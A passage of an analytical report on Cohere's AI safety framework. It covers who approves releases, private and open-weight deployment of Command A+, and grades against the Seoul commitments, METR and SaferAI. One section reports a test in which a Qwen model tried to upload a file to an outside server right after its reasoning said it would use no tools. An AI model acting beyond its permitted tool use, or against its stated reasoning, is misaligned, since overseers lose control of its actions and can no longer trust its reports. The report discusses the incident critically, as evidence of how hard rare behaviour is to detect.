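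A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it refuses just as often. Suppose the older and newer models both agree to help with 5 of every 100 requests for a cyberattack, and succeed at those as often as they do on Terminal-Bench Hard. The older model would complete 0.15 attacks per 100 requests and the newer one 1.25, about eight times as many, even though their refusal scores would be identical. These figures are only an illustration, because real attacks differ from benchmark tasks.

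Cohere can add tests as new abilities appear, as it did after the exercise with reworded instructions. It can also run a new test on an old model to get a score for comparison. But it would still need a capability threshold to determine how much hacking ability is too much, and it has declined to set one.

### Who makes the final decision

A model that passes the tests still needs a person's approval. Under the framework, the chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, who bases it on the final evaluations. Customers can run their own tests before using the model.

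It is unclear whether Phil Blunsom kept this authority when he gave up the title of chief scientist in 2025, or whether it passed to Joelle Pineau or back to Aidan Gomez.

All three are responsible for developing or selling the models, so each has a reason to want them released on time. The modelling team also evaluates its own work. Cohere uses outsiders for security tests and sometimes for red teaming, but the framework gives no outside reviewer, board committee or separate safety team the power to stop a release.

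Cohere published *Building trust in AI*, a post about its approach to AI governance, on 10 December 2025. It is unclear whether the post changed who approves a release. In 2026, Cohere's legal page listed its governance approach and the framework as separate documents, which suggests that the newer document did not replace the framework. Cohere promised in February 2025 to update the framework, but version 1.0 is probably still current.

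European rules might add another check. The European Commission lists Cohere as a signatory of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". It is unclear whether any of Cohere's models are in that group.

### When Cohere cannot see the model in use

When Cohere can see how people use a model, it monitors for malicious requests and closes the accounts of people who abuse the model. It can't do this in private deployments, which Cohere's documentation for Command A+ describes as the usual case. Customers are then responsible for monitoring.

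This arrangement is reasonable for many customers. A bank has security staff, legal duties and records of what its employees do, and may be better placed than Cohere to catch an employee who asks for malware. But customers differ, and Cohere promises only to make sure they understand their responsibility. It does not describe any check that they carry it out. The low rating for malware therefore depends on controls that Cohere often cannot observe.

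A business setting can also make a failure worse. Cohere (2026) advertised Command A+ as a model for "sovereign critical infrastructure". In September of that year, Gomez wrote that failures at banks, telecom networks and defense ministries can disrupt essential services far beyond one user. None of the four examples in the harm table covers such a failure. If Cohere assesses risk in context, it has to count the greater severity of failures in these settings as well as the lower likelihood of misuse.

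Cohere itself has warned customers not to rely too much on private servers. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes an October 2026 test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a task for security analysts. The model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

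The incident is weak evidence of spying. The file held only a short test string. The behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and repeating the same prompt produced a normal answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Outside researchers thought a training quirk was more likely, and Cohere could not tell which explanation was right. Nick Frosst still warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", as quoted in Constantin's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026). Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers who want to run their own models.

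The incident is better evidence that rare behavior is hard to find before release. Something that happens once in 100,000 calls has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 calls. Testers would need roughly 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It would barely change the average scores when two versions are compared. After a private deployment, Cohere would depend on the customer to notice it.

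### Command A+ and open weights

A model with open weights is no longer confined to business settings. On 20 May 2026, Cohere published the weights of Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. VentureBeat reported that Gomez called this a first for the company. Cohere had set stricter terms for the open version of Command A in March 2025. On that model's page, Cohere Labs specified a noncommercial license and required users to follow an acceptable use policy.

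The page for Command A+ has no such policy. Cohere's usage policy still covers customers who sign a commercial agreement, but someone who downloads the open version does not need one. A written policy would give Cohere grounds to object to misuse, though it would not stop a determined criminal.

The smallest version of Command A+ runs on two Nvidia H100 chips or one newer B200, which a small company or an individual can rent. The Cohere Labs page for that version showed 86,408 downloads in a month. The number of users is probably lower, since one person or automated system can download the files many times. Some users are probably working without an employer's supervision, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. The principle of assessing risk in context implies that Cohere should rate malware as more likely for this release than for a tool inside a bank.

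Cohere published little about the model's safety. The launch post has results for reasoning, coding, translation and speed, but neither the post nor the model's page has any for safety. In the documentation, Cohere lists Safety Modes as a feature and says it filtered toxic or harmful content out of the training data, but gives no test results.

Cohere may have tested Command A+ and kept the results private, or published them elsewhere. But in the framework, Cohere says it normally tests new versions on benchmarks such as BOLD and publishes the results, as it did for Command R and Command R+. Without safety scores for Command A+ and the models before it, outsiders cannot check whether the release met the "no significant regressions" rule.

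## How the framework compares with the Seoul commitments and with other companies'

Cohere was one of 16 companies that agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments") at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

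Cohere met the deadline by publishing its framework during the Paris summit, and presented it as part of its Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports that six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had published no framework at the time of its assessment.

### Checking the promises

| Promise at Seoul | What the Cohere framework contains | Kept? |
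|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework before the French summit | Version 1.0, published during the summit | Yes |
| Focus on severe risks | Some severe harms, but priority for likely ones | Partly |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | A rule against "significant regressions", with no examples of intolerable risk | Mostly not |
| Set out what happens if a model crosses a threshold, including a halt | A promise to fix regressions before release | Mostly not |
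| Protect unreleased model weights | Strict limits on staff access | Yes |
| Assign roles and resources | One executive with final authority over releases | Partly |
| Explain how outsiders take part | Named reviewers of the framework and possible outside testers | Mostly |

The Seoul commitments do not define "severe", which gives Cohere some room to interpret the term. Its harm ratings include child sexual abuse material and malware, so it covers severe harms. But Cohere focuses on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring", and a risk can be severe without being likely. The framework also leaves out weapons and autonomy.

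Signatories can also define a threshold in different ways, using a model's abilities, its safeguards or the setting in which customers use it, as long as someone can check whether the model has crossed it. The case for counting Cohere's release rule as such a threshold is weak, because an outsider cannot reliably check a rule that leaves "significant" undefined, and a comparison with earlier versions cannot show that any version's risk is tolerable.

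The framework has a similar gap on the promise to halt. Cohere says it fixes regressions before release, so it should not release a model with an unrepaired regression. This partly covers the promise about deployment, but a model with a dangerous new ability could pass the release rule without any regression. The framework also has no provision for stopping development.

Cohere's best defense may be that the commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that its models do not qualify. But it did not make that argument in the framework, which has "Frontier Model" in its title, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the document among published frontier frameworks. Even if none of Cohere's current models qualifies, a threshold is most useful when a company sets it before building a model that might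 cross it.

The commitments also let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Cohere explained why it rejects capability thresholds, which is better than omitting them without comment, but it replaced them with a rule that serves a different purpose.

### What most other companies include

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published policies in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements that many of them share. Cohere's framework has four: protection of model weights, safeguards for deployed models, accountability and a plan for updates. It lacks the other five:

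- capability thresholds, which nine of the twelve policies have;
- conditions for halting deployment, also in nine;
- conditions for halting development, in eight;
- tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, in seven;
- a timetable for testing, in nine.

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere has the fewest, one fewer than either Nvidia or the South Korean internet company Naver. It is also the only one of the twelve with no condition for halting either development or deployment.

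One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The eleven policies other than Cohere's all cover biological weapons in some form. METR lists the risks Cohere's covers as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Nvidia's policy covers discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so one policy can address both present and catastrophic harms.

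METR's count records whether a policy contains an element, not how good the element is. Cohere, where one executive is in charge of releases, gets the same credit for accountability as OpenAI, which has an internal safety advisory group and a board committee that can review decisions.

### SaferAI's grades

Stelling and Murray's study does grade the details. They and their four co-authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit specializing in AI risk management. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They marked each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard, and gave firm promises higher marks than phrases such as "we may consider".

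Cohere came last:

| Dimension | Weight | Cohere | Median | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 7% | 16% | 26% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 5% | 17% | 21% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 25% | 12% | 21% | 41% |
| Risk governance | 25% | 7% | 20% | 49% |
| Total | 100% | 8% | 18% | 34% |

Cohere's total is the average of its scores on the four equally weighted dimensions, (7 + 5 + 12 + 7) ÷ 4 = 7.75, which rounds to 8 percent. The standard is demanding, and the highest total, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that copied the best-scoring answer to every criterion from the twelve frameworks would get 54 percent.

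Cohere did best on prioritizing severe and probable risks. It scored 75 percent, the highest mark on that criterion, because it describes how it chooses priorities and publishes likelihood and severity ratings for its examples. The mark seems generous, since the ratings cover only four harms. The criterion accounts for only 0.6 percent of the weighted total, so it added less than half a percentage point to Cohere's overall score.

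Cohere also tied with Meta for the highest mark, 50 percent, on looking for new risks after release. It got 50 percent each for sharing test results and for telling the public which risks it covers. It got 25 percent for sharing information with other companies and governments, more than OpenAI's 10 percent but much less than the 90 percent that Anthropic and G42 each got.

Stelling and colleagues explained each mark and suggested improvements. The main ones for Cohere were:

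- Set a maximum acceptable risk in advance, as the probability of a given amount of harm. One of the study's general examples is a chance below 1 percent per year of more than US$500 million in economic damage.
- Define the test results that would trigger stronger safeguards, and say which safeguards apply at each level. Cohere lists many safeguards but does not connect them to levels of risk.
- Search for unknown risks before release, and describe the method, resources and expertise involved.
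- Give better reasons for leaving out weapons and loss of control, and cite the studies it considers weak. Cohere does link to one review, on biology.

They also criticized Cohere for not saying what would make it reconsider those exclusions. This is probably the easiest gap for Cohere to close without giving up its position, since it can ask for better evidence and still say in advance what evidence would be good enough.

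### What the low grade shows

The study measures written commitments and grades whether a process exists on paper, not whether it works. It warns that a company with good internal practices and a thin document could score below one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.

The study gave Cohere 0 percent for internal audit because its framework does not mention any. But Cohere's *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) says the company holds ISO 27001 certification for managing information security and ISO 42001 certification for managing AI. Both standards require internal audits, so Cohere probably has some. Those audits check whether a company follows its management system, but they do not establish that a particular model is safe to release.

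Cohere's low score also partly reflects its disagreement with the standard used. Under that standard, a framework should cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and set thresholds for them, an approach Cohere disputes. The effect is probably largest in risk analysis, where most of the criteria concern thresholds. But leaving out that dimension would raise Cohere's average only to 8.7 percent, still last behind the coding startup Magic at 10 percent and Naver at 11 percent.

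Cohere's low governance scores are harder to explain as a difference of opinion about risk. It scored 0 percent on ten of the 20 governance criteria. The framework mentions no board committee for risk, no procedure for escalating incidents, no protection for employees who report problems, and nobody assigned to challenge management's decisions. These measures would help with the risks Cohere does acknowledge. For example, a reviewer with the power to stop a release could catch a model that treats job applicants unfairly as well as one that helps with weapons.

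Banks have long used risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and Cohere sells to banks, so it would be odd for Cohere to consider such checks impractical. Other companies also write little about governance. Google DeepMind scored 12 percent and Meta 15 percent, although DeepMind's parent and Meta are large public companies with boards and auditors. Their low scores are another reason not to assume that a company lacks a practice because its framework doesn't mention it.

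SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, disclosed in the study, because it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third overall with 24 percent and second in governance with 38 percent. This is a good reason to be cautious about G42's rank, but it does not explain Cohere's. Without G42, Cohere would still be last and the median would still be 18 percent.

The study contains at least one error about Cohere. It attributes to the company a sentence about studying models in use that does not appear in Cohere's framework. The study cites this sentence to support Cohere's 25 percent score on a criterion about monitoring safeguards. That score added only half a point to Cohere's total, so the error favored Cohere but could not have changed the result much.

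The grades cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short. The paper also found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025. The gap between Cohere and the other companies may therefore be smaller now than the grades suggest, even if Cohere's own framework has not improved.

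### Cohere's position under EU and California law

Cohere has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It announced its intention to sign in July 2025 and asked for flexibility in how the EU applies the code. A year later Cohere (2026) confirmed that it had signed and announced that it had also joined a second code, on marking AI-generated content, which does not deal with catastrophic risk.

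The general-purpose code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every signatory's general-purpose models, but its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

It is unclear how much computation Cohere used to train Command A+, but the hardware it needs gives a rough upper limit on its size. Its smallest version can run on two Nvidia H100 chips, which together have 160 gigabytes of memory. If that version uses half a byte for each parameter, a common form of compression, the model can have at most about 320 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, so a model of that size would reach 10²⁵ operations after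 about 5 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the number of operations. Command A+ could therefore be above or below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

If it is above the line, version 1.0 of Cohere's framework does not meet the code, which requires measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Cohere would then have to write the kind of threshold it rejected in February 2025.

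California's Senate Bill 53 is less likely to affect Cohere for now. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. On the same assumptions, Command A+ would need more than 50 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so it probably falls below it. The law requires a published framework only from developers that also had more than US$500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Cohere expected to reach US$200 million in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, so it was almost certainly too small to need one in 2026.

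A developer that does meet both conditions must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and faces fines of up to US$1 million for each violation of its own framework. The Seoul commitments carry no fines. Cohere's promises about thresholds and halting remain voluntary unless one of its models has systemic risk under EU law.
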